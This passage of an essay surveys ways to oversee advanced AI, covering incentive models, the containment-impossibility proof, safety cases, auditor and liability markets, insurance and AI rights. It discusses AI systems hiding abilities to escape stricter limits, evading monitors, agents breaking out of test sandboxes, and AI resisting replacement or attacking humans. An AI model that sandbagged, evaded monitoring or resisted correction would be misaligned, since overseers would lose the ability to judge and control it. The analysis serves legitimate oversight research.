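| Abler agents are more biased | Weaker | $800 | $100 | $800 |
| | Stronger | $1,000 | $400 | $600 |

When abler agents are less biased, the test lets the overseer do as well as it would with full information. The stronger agent would lose by pretending to be the weaker one, since its ceiling would drop from $900 to $600, and the weaker agent cannot pass the harder test. The test of ability therefore also reveals the agent's bias.

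When abler agents are more biased, the same test is useless. The stronger agent gets a ceiling of $600 if it shows its full ability and $800 if it performs like the weaker one, so it hides its ability and both get $800. The overseer can do better by ignoring the test and setting one ceiling for everyone, and the best such ceiling is about $708 if the two kinds are equally common. The model measures the organisation's loss by the square of each error. That loss is about 11% higher than under full knowledge with the $708 ceiling, and about 16% higher when both agents get $800.

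In Bergemann and colleagues' model, an overseer can rely on a test only if showing more ability never reduces a system's access. But the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all attach stricter conditions to models that show dangerous abilities. This is sensible if the scores are accurate, but it gives a strategic model a reason to score low.

The overseer in the model doesn't know which agent it has, but it does know how bias changes with ability. For real systems, that relationship is one of the main points in dispute. Some people expect abler systems to converge on human values, and others expect the opposite. Bergemann and colleagues also consider a case in which systems of middling ability are the most biased. The best policy in that case is to treat the middle group alike and give more freedom to systems that prove exceptionally able. An overseer who wrongly believed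 that this was the situation would give the most freedom to the most dangerous systems.

Interpretability helps here even if it leaves the system unchanged, because an overseer who knows the system better can safely allow it to do more. In the invoice example, an overseer who is sure that the bias is $200 sets the ceiling at $800. If the overseer instead thinks the bias is equally likely to be zero or $400, the average is still $200, but the best ceiling drops to about $717 because large errors do disproportionately more harm.

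Another option is to have a weaker but more trusted AI oversee the stronger one. In the model, people can get exactly the outcome they want by letting a weak monitor choose the strong system's rewards from a well-designed list, even if they do not know the monitor's bias. But the monitor must be able to see the strong system's bias, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make such monitoring possible in the UK institute's tests of new models, and found that many are weakening, some faster than expected.

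Overseers can also extend trust in stages. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the model over time, so that a system's conduct affects what the overseer later permits. The overseer can then encourage good behaviour with the prospect of more freedom. Tian also finds that perfect knowledge of a system's abilities and aims would not generally be enough if its actions stayed hidden, so an audit before release cannot replace monitoring afterwards. However, the threat of losing future permissions does not deter a system that will soon be able to act without them.

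### The proof that no universal checker exists

A more sweeping objection holds that nobody could reliably audit a superintelligence, however good their methods. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) bases this objection on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure can do this for every program and every input.

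The proof about AI shows that a perfect harm checker cannot exist, because it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Such a checker could examine any program and its input and always answer correctly, in finite time, whether running the program would harm people. For any harmless program T, someone could write a new program that runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program would harm people exactly when T stops, so the checker's verdict on it would reveal whether T stops.

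Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input, and they conclude that containing it is impossible. They add that, by a related theorem, no procedure can decide for every machine whether it is superintelligent.

The mathematics is sound, but it rules out less than the title suggests. It rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, a limit that also applies to ordinary software. No procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever delete a file, but engineers can prove that a particular program won't. The definition of containment also requires a strategy that blocks harmful actions and permits all others. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an overseer that blocks whatever it cannot prove safe, though such an overseer will sometimes block harmless actions.

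The busy beaver problem, one of the paper's own illustrations, supports this reply. The problem is to find the most that a program of a given size can write before it stops, and no general method can solve it. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody had solved the case of machines with five working states. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge solved this case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

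Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers formally verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a superintelligence useful enough to tackle epidemics or poverty would be too general for such methods. This is a judgement about difficulty and does not follow from their theorem. It is reasonable for today's models, because nobody has a mathematical definition of harming people, let alone a way to prove that a model with billions of weights will never do it. Proofs of narrower properties are more realistic, for example that the software around an agent gives it no route to the internet. Such a proof would cover the design but not mistakes in setting it up, such as the misconfiguration that caused Anthropic's four incidents by connecting a supposedly closed test to the internet.

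When engineers cannot prove that a system is safe, they often write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that it is safe enough for a stated use. A reviewer can then examine each step separately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) largely follows this form. In the part on misaligned models, the company argues from eight numbered claims and lists the argument's limitations. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour without the company knowing. Anthropic offers four lines of evidence for this and rates each as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

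Weaker pieces of evidence can add up to a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they are independent. One of Anthropic's four pieces of evidence is its assessment of the models' alignment, and the company concedes that models may recognize they are being evaluated more often than it believes. A reviewer can at least see which part of the argument that doubt affects and how much depends on it. The published report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is useful as a check for errors but hard to count as independent.

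### Why separate checks start to fail together

Institutions usually rely on several imperfect checks. If three independent checks each miss a problem 10% of the time, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if all three depend on the same ability, they miss the problem together whenever that ability fails, and the overall miss rate is back to 10%.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that superintelligence would have this effect on political institutions. Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of superintelligent AI, imagines giving such a system a limited public role, such as checking compliance with treaties. Elected governments keep all their other powers and can suspend or end the role. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to carry out its mandate, and judges the arrangement on six dimensions drawn mainly from political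 theory.

| Dimension | What it requires | Result for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can follow and assess the reasons for decisions that bind them | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can see its conduct, demand reasons and impose penalties | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
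| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power over them | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | Fails, but better design may help |
| Resilience | The wider system keeps working if it fails | Fails, but better design may help |

When one check on an institution is weak, the others normally still work. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, for example, but legislators with staff economists can see whether it has met its inflation target, question its officials and replace them. With a superintelligence, people would have to understand its reasons, evaluate its performance and contest its decisions, all of which require some ability to judge the system independently. Without that ability, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all weaken at the same time.

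Interpretability is again the natural reply, and Rost accepts it in part. Reasoning can be opaque, meaning that people lack the tools to read it, or incomprehensible, meaning that they could not follow it even with a complete record. Better tools may solve the problem of opacity. If the difficulty turns out to be mostly opacity, Rost concedes, the failure of legitimacy becomes an ordinary technical problem. There is room for optimism, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A person can check a solution to a puzzle that they could never have solved. But many public decisions cannot be checked this way, and their effects may take decades to appear.

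The failures of legitimacy and non-domination follow closely from how Rost defines the case. The dimensions require that people understand and contest those who govern them, and the AI is by definition beyond their understanding. To the objection that this builds the conclusion into the premises, Rost replies that the same dimensions give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing well on accountability and a secret sentencing algorithm doing poorly on legitimacy. This shows that the test can be passed, but the objection still has some force. The observation that the checks share a hidden dependency is more informative, because it gives a reason not to count three reassuring reports as three separate pieces of evidence.

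Rost looked for early signs of the pattern in a second paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which rates six existing or proposed models of oversight on six dimensions. It rates the US regulator of medical devices that use AI as strained on one dimension, the UK AI Security Institute as strained or failing on four, and the frontier companies' voluntary commitments as strained or failing on all six. The trend fits the theory, but the companies' commitments also have the weakest institutional design, and Rost acknowledges that the sample cannot separate the two explanations. The ratings are also one person's judgement.

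The ratings suggest where audits can still help. Legitimacy and non-domination are under strain almost everywhere, while corrigibility and resilience seem to depend more on how well people design the institution. A regulator can order a company to shut a system down without understanding how the system thinks, just as nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being as clever as the physicists who run them.

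This adds to the case for auditing the whole company, because an auditor who could never follow a superintelligence's reasoning can still find out who can stop a training run and whether the shutdown procedure works. These checks show whether people could still act if the AI were unsafe, assuming it cannot tamper with the records or defeat the shutdown, but they do not show that it is safe.

The remaining option is to avoid building systems that nobody can check. Rost points to a US procedure under which the manufacturer of an AI medical device agrees in advance which changes it may make, and any other change needs a new review. Frontier companies could likewise agree to stop at set levels of capability until outside reviewers are satisfied. Jakub Pachocki's proposal for common limits rests on similar reasoning.

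To stop in time, overseers have to know when a system has reached the limit. A low test score is poor evidence that a system is still below the limit, because the system can conceal ability. A limit on the computation used in training avoids that problem, since auditors can check it from the hardware and its records, but better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation. Anthropic also says, as a limitation of its risk assessment, that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. The limit would therefore have to be set some distance below the level auditors can handle.

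## Markets for oversight: competing auditors, insurance and liability

Even an auditor able to detect every fault in an AI system may not report one if doing so would lose the client. Several proposals therefore try to ensure that someone profits from honest oversight and loses money when it fails. That could be an auditor, a private regulator with a government licence, an insurer, an injured person who can sue, or an investor. Supporters hope private firms will hire scarce experts and develop new tests faster than a government department could.

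### When the audited company pays

The audited company usually chooses and pays its auditor. If the auditor finds a serious problem, the company can hire another auditor the next year, which gives auditors who want to stay in business a reason to be lenient.

Some of the best evidence of how much damage this does comes from Indian factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996, a court-ordered scheme required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the plant and the regulator.

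The written rules were strict, but a plant could still buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the readings. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could not audit more than 15 plants a year, or the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

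All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part in the experiment. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Each reading had a 20% chance of an unannounced second measurement by an independent agency.
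- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the second measurements.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Such false reports were 80% less common under the new rules. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

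Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although other evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. But the same conflict of interest exists outside Gujarat. They cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business to lose.

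Under the White House Accord, AI companies hire their own auditors, much as Gujarat's plants did. A central fund and random assignment would be easy to copy if there were enough qualified auditors. Second measurements would also work for many claims about AI. Another team could check a sandbox's network settings, or rerun a test to see whether the first auditor had actually run it. But repeat checks are designed to catch auditors who lie, and they help much less if a model hides an ability from both teams.

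### Why bounties can backfire

Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Both eyes open*, modelled what happens if a government tries to improve audits by paying auditors for every unsafe company they catch. They found that these payments can destroy the auditing market they are meant to create.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. An auditor chooses whether to invest in good tests, which cost one unit more per company than poor ones. In the main example, good tests catch an unsafe company 60% of the time and poor tests never do. A company that skips safety work develops AI 1.5 times as fast, but if an auditor catches it, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company. Companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave, but the government cannot, so it has to pay according to results.

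The model compares two ways of paying. A bounty, which Bova and colleagues call an adversarial incentive, rewards the auditor for each unsafe company caught. A vigilant incentive pays every auditor, but the government takes the money back if it discovers unsafe behaviour that the auditor missed. With a payment of 1.2 units, an auditor can expect the following profit per company:

| Payment | How companies behave | Profit with good tests | Profit with poor tests |
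|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 |
| Bounty | Safe only if the tests are good | −1.00 | 0 |
| Vigilant | Always unsafe | −0.57 | 0 |
| Vigilant | Safe only if the tests are good | +0.20 | 0 |

The bounty fails because good tests deter companies from being unsafe, which leaves nobody to catch. The auditor has then spent the extra unit on good tests and earns nothing for it, however large the bounty. Auditors learn to stop paying for good tests, and companies go back to cutting corners. The vigilant incentive pays auditors for deterring unsafe behaviour, so any payment above one unit makes good tests worthwhile once companies respond to them.

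A vigilant incentive is harder to get started where companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, as the table's third row shows. A larger payment would solve this, but it would also encourage strict auditing when the risk is low and society would gain from faster development. The benefits also shrink when the model has ten AI companies instead of 50, which is worrying because only a handful of companies train the most capable AI systems.

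The scheme also depends on the government discovering what auditors missed, which Bova and colleagues say takes a strong capacity to monitor AI incidents. When the failure is an ordinary one, such as an agent breaking into another company's server, the victim is likely to complain and the government can reclaim the fee. A superintelligent system that concealed its aims might give no sign that the auditor had missed anything until it was too late for the refund to matter. Deterrence would also disappear if even the best tests could not detect the danger, because companies would have no reason to treat good auditors differently from poor ones.

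### What governments keep for themselves

Other dangerous industries have had to decide which checks to leave to private auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it in nine cases, eight of them in the United States. The cases cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

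Public bodies tend to do more of this work themselves when a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain, the evidence is sensitive, and checking a company's claims is expensive. They are also more involved where a few companies dominate the industry. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence while the public body supervises the auditors, because there are too many kinds of device for officials to test them all.

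Advanced AI looks more like aviation by these measures. The risks are uncertain, the test results may reveal how to misuse a model, and there are few enough developers for a public body to examine them directly. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Under public supervision, private auditors could audit company governance and security and run simpler tests that only require sending requests to the model. Large jurisdictions such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this.

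The comparison describes what regulators do and, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, does not measure how well it works. An industry might have public inspectors because they are effective, or because a scandal led legislators to create them and nobody has reconsidered since. Nine cases cannot show which explanation is right. But governments have rarely left the most dangerous technologies to auditors the companies choose, and a proposal to do so for superintelligence would need an unusually good reason.

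### Regulators that compete for customers

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. These regulators would have more power than auditors have and would be under closer government control. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.

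Regulatory markets are meant to fix two problems. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and keep them up to date. If companies write the rules instead, no elected official has decided how much risk is acceptable. In a regulatory market, elected governments would set the outcomes, and private regulators would compete to find the best way to achieve them.

An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. Hadfield and Clark work through the example of stopping people from using AI models to make biological weapons. The government would announce when it expected to license private testing firms and the date by which every developer of a frontier model must have a contract with one. A panel of experts would then license firms whose tests justified high confidence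 that a model would not significantly help terrorists make such weapons. The panel would reassess the firms often at first, and tighten or clarify the standard as it learned more.

The private regulator could write rules, inspect, build its own monitoring software and, where the government allowed it, collect fines. Companies could switch to a cheaper or less disruptive rival, but should not be able to switch to a less safe one, because every private regulator must show that it achieves the required outcomes to get and keep a licence. Government auditors would check this, for instance by attacking systems that the private regulator had approved. A private regulator that failed these checks could face new conditions, a suspension or the loss of its licence.

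Companies may still shop for the laxest regulator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a private regulator earns an extra $20 million a year by going easy on clients, and that its licence is worth $100 million in future profits. The threat of losing the licence deters laxity only if the government has more than a 20% chance each year of catching it. Hadfield and Clark accept that the scheme depends on governments being able and willing to catch lax regulators. They cite the credit-rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the FAA's underfunded supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

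They still see some advantages for the government. Officials would supervise perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies, and each regulator would have a reason to report rivals who cheated. A private regulator could also hold licences from several countries and apply each country's requirements, so governments would not have to agree on one set of rules.

Few companies develop frontier AI, however. Hadfield and Clark say that competition between regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a given type of AI. Even with six companies and three regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and might lose half its income by offending one of them. The government could limit how often companies switch regulators, but switching is supposed to keep the regulators efficient.

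Measuring outcomes is a deeper difficulty with superintelligence. A government can compare private regulators' records by counting car accidents, but it cannot wait to count losses of control over superintelligent systems, because the first might be irreversible. Its experts would instead have to judge whether the regulators' methods were good enough, as in the biological weapons example, which requires much of the technical knowledge that the government was short of in the first place.

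A less ambitious version is already before legislators. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman describe independent verification organisations, which would hold government licences and test whether AI developers meet outcomes set by the government. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which published the essay. Under a bill introduced in Ohio, a court would presume that a developer who had submitted to such verification had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. This would give companies a strong reason to volunteer, but a lax verifier would be selling protection from lawsuits, making the power to withdraw its licence even more important.

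### Making companies pay for the harm

Liability lets someone who has been harmed sue the company, which must pay if a court finds it responsible. The prospect of paying gives the company a reason to take precautions beforehand, and it can choose them itself, using knowledge that a regulator may not have.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that existing American law exposes AI companies to too little liability. *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that under negligence law, an injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. If a driver hits somebody, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, an AI company that had run all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the tests were inadequate. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability, which would make AI companies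 pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, as it already does for people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

Strict liability still fails when the harm is greater than the company can pay for. Suppose that some safety work would reduce the chance of a $50 trillion loss from 1% to 0.5%. The work would be worth $250 billion to society, but only $5 billion to a company that can lose at most $1 trillion. If the work cost $6 billion, the company would refuse to do it, although society would gain more than 40 times that amount. A precaution is worth to a company the reduction in probability multiplied by the damage or by the most the company can lose, whichever is smaller. If the possible loss doubled to $100 trillion, the company's incentive to prevent it would not increase.

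The gap is far wider for extinction. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses a standard economic value of life to estimate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. Halving that risk would be worth $50,000 each, or about $17 trillion for the 340 million people in the United States. The company's share of the benefit would still be $5 billion. *Foom Liability*, a blog post that favours liability, guesses that because of such cases liability would provide a tenth of the ideal incentive, compared with a fiftieth in the $50 trillion example.

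Weil proposes charging companies for disasters that nearly happened. For example, an AI system might manipulate people into joining a drug trial, and some of them might suffer serious side effects and sue. The harm would be small enough to compensate, but it would show that the system was willing to deceive people, and a more patient system might have waited until it could do much worse. Weil would have the court add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victims' losses, to reflect the catastrophe the company risked.

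How well this works depends on how many near misses occur for every catastrophe. If there were 1,000, courts could make the company in the example bear the full expected cost of a $50 trillion loss by charging it $50 billion for each near miss. If there were 50, they would have to charge $1 trillion, which is everything the company has. If there were ten, they would have to charge $5 trillion, but the company has only $1 trillion, so it would bear at most a fifth of the expected cost. Weil acknowledges that even punitive damages are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks if near misses are that rare.

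The courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that did not happen. And companies might find it cheaper to prevent the near misses than to reduce the danger behind them, for example by training a system not to do anything that leads to a lawsuit. In the LessWrong discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil partly answers this objection by saying that punitive damages would apply only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. The condition is sensible, but a court would need to understand the system rather well to apply it.

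Another way to raise the cap is to make the frontier companies share any damages that one of them cannot pay, as a proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests. A version in Lawfare is modeled on the state associations through which American insurers cover the claims against a failed insurer. If the companies could pay $5 trillion between them, the safety work in the example would be worth $25 billion to the group instead of $5 billion, though that is still only a tenth of what it is worth to society. Each company would also have a reason to watch the others for recklessness, but a careful one might reasonably object to paying for a rival that it had no power to stop.

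### What insurers can add

A company that fears lawsuits may buy insurance. Because the insurer pays the claims, it also has a reason to prevent harm. It inspects the company, bases the premium on the risk, requires certain precautions and may refuse to pay if the company ignores them. An insurer can therefore do some of a regulator's work, as long as it can estimate the risk and has enough money to cover the claims.

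The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) hopes to build this market. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025), and works with large insurers that provide policies to companies meeting its standards. In February 2026 it announced a policy for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software. The policy covers data leaks and financial losses from an AI agent's false statements. It is based on a safety standard with 50 requirements, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

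Some other major insurers are starting to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* by Trout (2026), a researcher at AIUC. Trout also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy enough cover for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already face. The market is therefore growing for businesses that use AI, while the companies that build the most capable systems struggle to find enough cover.

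AIUC's founders argue largely from history. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist recall that a fire insurer Benjamin Franklin helped to found in Philadelphia in 1752 encouraged people to build in brick. An insurer that covers a whole street saves money whenever a fire does not spread, whereas a single homeowner gains little from protecting the neighbours' houses. American insurers later developed crash ratings for cars and lobbied for airbags. Trout also points to workplace injuries, which fell by half between 1926 and 1945 after the law made employers liable and insurers sent in safety engineers.

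These examples are encouraging, but other things were changing at the same time, and the founders have a company to promote. The examples also involve frequent harms, such as fires and crashes, so insurers could count them, see which precautions worked, and adjust their premiums. Trout and colleagues concede that nobody yet has good models of frontier AI risks, and that insurers cannot reward the right behaviour without such models.

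Commercial nuclear power is a better test, because serious accidents are rare. In the 1970s, according to Trout, insurers expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. That estimate turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years. The insurers also inspected plants and rated their safety. Their record suggests that people with money at stake can estimate a rare risk better than officials. But engineers understood the physics of the reactors being insured, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was inspecting the same plants.

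AI is also hard to insure because many clients may rely on the same model and suffer losses together. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect claims of about $100 million and will rarely pay more than twice that. Now suppose all the clients use the same AI model, and a single flaw would affect them all. Expected claims are still $100 million, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion, which would bankrupt it if it had set aside only $200 million. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) identifies such shared components as one of the main obstacles to insuring AI, along with the difficulty of seeing how models work and uncertainty about who is liable.

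Insurers tend to withdraw when a risk of this kind becomes visible. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, many limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and the US government had to support the market. A $50 trillion loss would be about 1,500 times as large. Insurers could not pay such a claim, so the risk of one can have little effect on the premium.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, since somebody else pays for part of the damage. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout quotes, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that encourages safety. An insurer may find it cheaper to fight claims than to prevent harm. After some cyberattacks, insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the insured company, because the findings might have become evidence of negligence. The company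 then learned less about how to prevent the next attack.

Trout agrees that the market will not solve these problems without help from the law. One remedy is to make developers liable for certain catastrophes without requiring proof of negligence, so that insurers spend less arguing about blame. Another is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The AI companies would insure each other, pay premiums based on the risks they took, and send inspectors whom no single company controlled. If they refused to form one, the government could make catastrophe cover compulsory and create a joint insurance pool. A mutual might spread safety practices well, but its members would be exposed to many of the same disasters and could not pay out more than their combined assets.

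### What investors could learn

Investors can punish a careless company before anyone sues it, by selling their shares or refusing to lend. To do so, they need to know what is happening inside it. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah*, propose using the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules that make listed companies publish information that matters to investors. They think the AI risks the public most needs to know about come from commercial pressure, and that talk of a runaway superintelligence distracts from those risks.

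Under these rules a company publishes a detailed report every year and a short notice soon after certain important events. Strauss and O'Reilly would also require a notice after AI incidents, including major failures, long outages and significant changes to a model's safeguards. The annual report would have to explain how the company manages AI risks and which suppliers it depends on. The SEC would publish guidance on what counts as important and bring cases against companies that misled investors. Private companies that raised very large sums would have to follow similar rules. Anthropic and OpenAI were private when Strauss and O'Reilly wrote, although Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026.

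Because investors can sue over misleading statements, companies would have a stronger reason to avoid understatements like the one METR found in Anthropic's risk report. This kind of disclosure would also be cheap, because the SEC, the accountants and the lawyers already exist.

Its main limitation is that it defines importance by what an investor would care about. Tomei and colleagues give a formula in which investors value a risky project at its expected return minus its uncertainty multiplied by how much they dislike uncertainty. Suppose two AI companies each expect to earn $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $2 billion at one and $8 billion at the other. An investor who multiplies the uncertainty by 0.5 will value them at $9 billion and $6 billion. Better disclosure would help that investor tell them apart. But the formula counts only the company's own returns, as Tomei and colleagues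 point out, and leaves out harm to other people unless someone adds it. A safety shortcut that raised profits and endangered only outsiders would make the company look more valuable.

Strauss and O'Reilly accept that disclosure will not fix every AI risk. Investors also cannot sell in time if a company's greatest danger is a sudden event that closes the stock market. Like insurance, disclosure is most useful for problems that recur or build up slowly enough for people to react.

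### Which harms a market can price

Markets work best on harms that happen often, that someone can afford to compensate, and that a court can trace to a particular company. Leaked customer data, false statements by an AI agent and intrusions into other companies' computers all fit these conditions fairly well. Their victims can sue, their costs can be measured, and insurers learn something from each claim that helps them assess the next.

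Other harms are harder to price even when they are modest. Weil notes that nobody could sue over the general spread of misinformation, or over a company that published its methods and so pushed its rivals to rush carelessly. Liability also does little to deter governments, which the law generally shields from lawsuits. Even if companies must pay for the harm they cause, they will do too little safety research, because each would be paying for work that also benefits its competitors.

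Insurance and liability cannot deal with extinction, because it would leave no claimant, court or insurer. A permanent loss of control over AI that people survived would be almost as difficult for them to address. Markets improve after a loss by raising prices and replacing managers, and people might no longer be able to do either. Requiring companies to buy more insurance cannot solve this, because a payout would not restore human control.

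Supporters reply that markets can still discourage the steps that lead to such a disaster. A more dangerous system might escape through the same kind of weakness as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, so an insurer that demanded better containment to avoid ordinary claims would also reduce the larger risk. Trout adds that even crude premiums would help if they rose with the scale of a company's use of its AI, because the company would have to pay for some of the future risk before expanding.

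This reply is convincing for dangers that cause smaller accidents first. It is much weaker for a system that behaves well until it no longer needs to, since such a system would produce no insurance claims before then and its owner would probably earn a discount for good conduct. Weil considers liability the best tool for most problems with AI, but he writes that if there is strong reason to expect few warnings, governments may need to approve AI systems in advance, as the US drug regulator does with medicines.

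## Competition among AI systems as a check on any one of them

A rival AI system of similar ability might notice a dangerous system before any court or insurer did, and might have its own reasons to stop it. Several proposals build on this hope, relying on prices, contracts and law to make many AI systems restrain one another so that nobody has to control a superintelligence directly.

Competition would keep any one AI system in check only if the systems had comparable abilities, none had a decisive lead, and they could not collude. People would also need property that keeps its value and laws that the AI systems cannot rewrite.

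### Dividing superintelligence into services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected a growing collection of AI services, each performing particular tasks, that together could automate anything people do. Drexler objected to researchers' usual picture of a superintelligence as a single mind pursuing goals. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes Drexler's view that agents are one kind of product and not "a natural or necessary engine of progress". A company developing a drug might buy a molecule from one service, a toxicity forecast from another and a trial plan from a third. Each service would have a defined job and a limited budget, and the company could compare forecasts from competing suppliers.

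Since then, developers have put much of their effort into general models that work as agents with little supervision. Customers have reason to want them because telling one system to run a business is easier than coordinating fifty services. Companies could still use narrow services for their riskiest work. But if agents earn more, competition will not keep AI narrow, and this version would need a rule limiting what agents may do.

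### A balance of power

If powerful AI agents exist, one that tried to seize control might face resistance from all the others. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib point out that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance. They see no obvious path from advanced AI to such dominance in a democracy, where elections, individual rights and the separation of powers work against it.

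The balance could still tip quickly if AI systems improve at different rates. Suppose five systems start out equal, but one doubles its ability every three months while the other four double theirs every six. After a year the leader is as strong as the other four combined, and after 18 months it is twice as strong as they are. Ability does not add up this neatly, but the example shows why rough equality today is weak evidence of equality next year.

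The number of AI systems can also overstate the number of competitors. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest that the first AI with human-level abilities might discourage investment in others. If its copies shared the same goals and could coordinate, even a million of them might amount to one competitor.

Even equally powerful systems need time to notice an attack and respond. If whoever strikes first wins, equality gives each of them a reason to strike early. Governments could try to keep the systems equal by breaking up the leading company, though more competitors tend to mean faster development. If the systems simply obey their owners, the balance of power is between a few powerful people.

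### Making trade pay better than conflict

An AI system that feared no rival might still avoid conflict with people if it gained more by trading with them. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, much as corporations can. Their proposal concerns systems that can plan, have goals somewhat different from people's, and have a real but uncertain chance of winning a conflict.

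Under present law such a system is its owner's property. The owner would want to replace it with a better-aligned one, and the system could foresee this and resist. Salib and Goldstein model the result with payoffs in arbitrary units:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| Humans leave AI systems alone | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

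Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000. Each would get 3,000 if they left each other alone. A contract not to attack would not help, because there might be no court left to enforce it. A promise not to shut AI systems down is also weak, since the burden of keeping it would fall on humans, who would be tempted to break it.

Small contracts are easier to enforce. A company might give an AI system computing time in exchange for a vaccine design, and either side could sue if the other did not deliver. In the model, each trade gives both sides 3 units and leaves them free to trade again. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than 5,000 units, and 5,000 is the most it could have gained by attacking.

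This result depends on what each side expects the other to do. As Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking. If trade is worth 5,001 units in total, trading is the better choice for a side only if it is about 99.9% sure that the other will not attack. If trade is worth 10,000 units, it only has to be about 17% sure.

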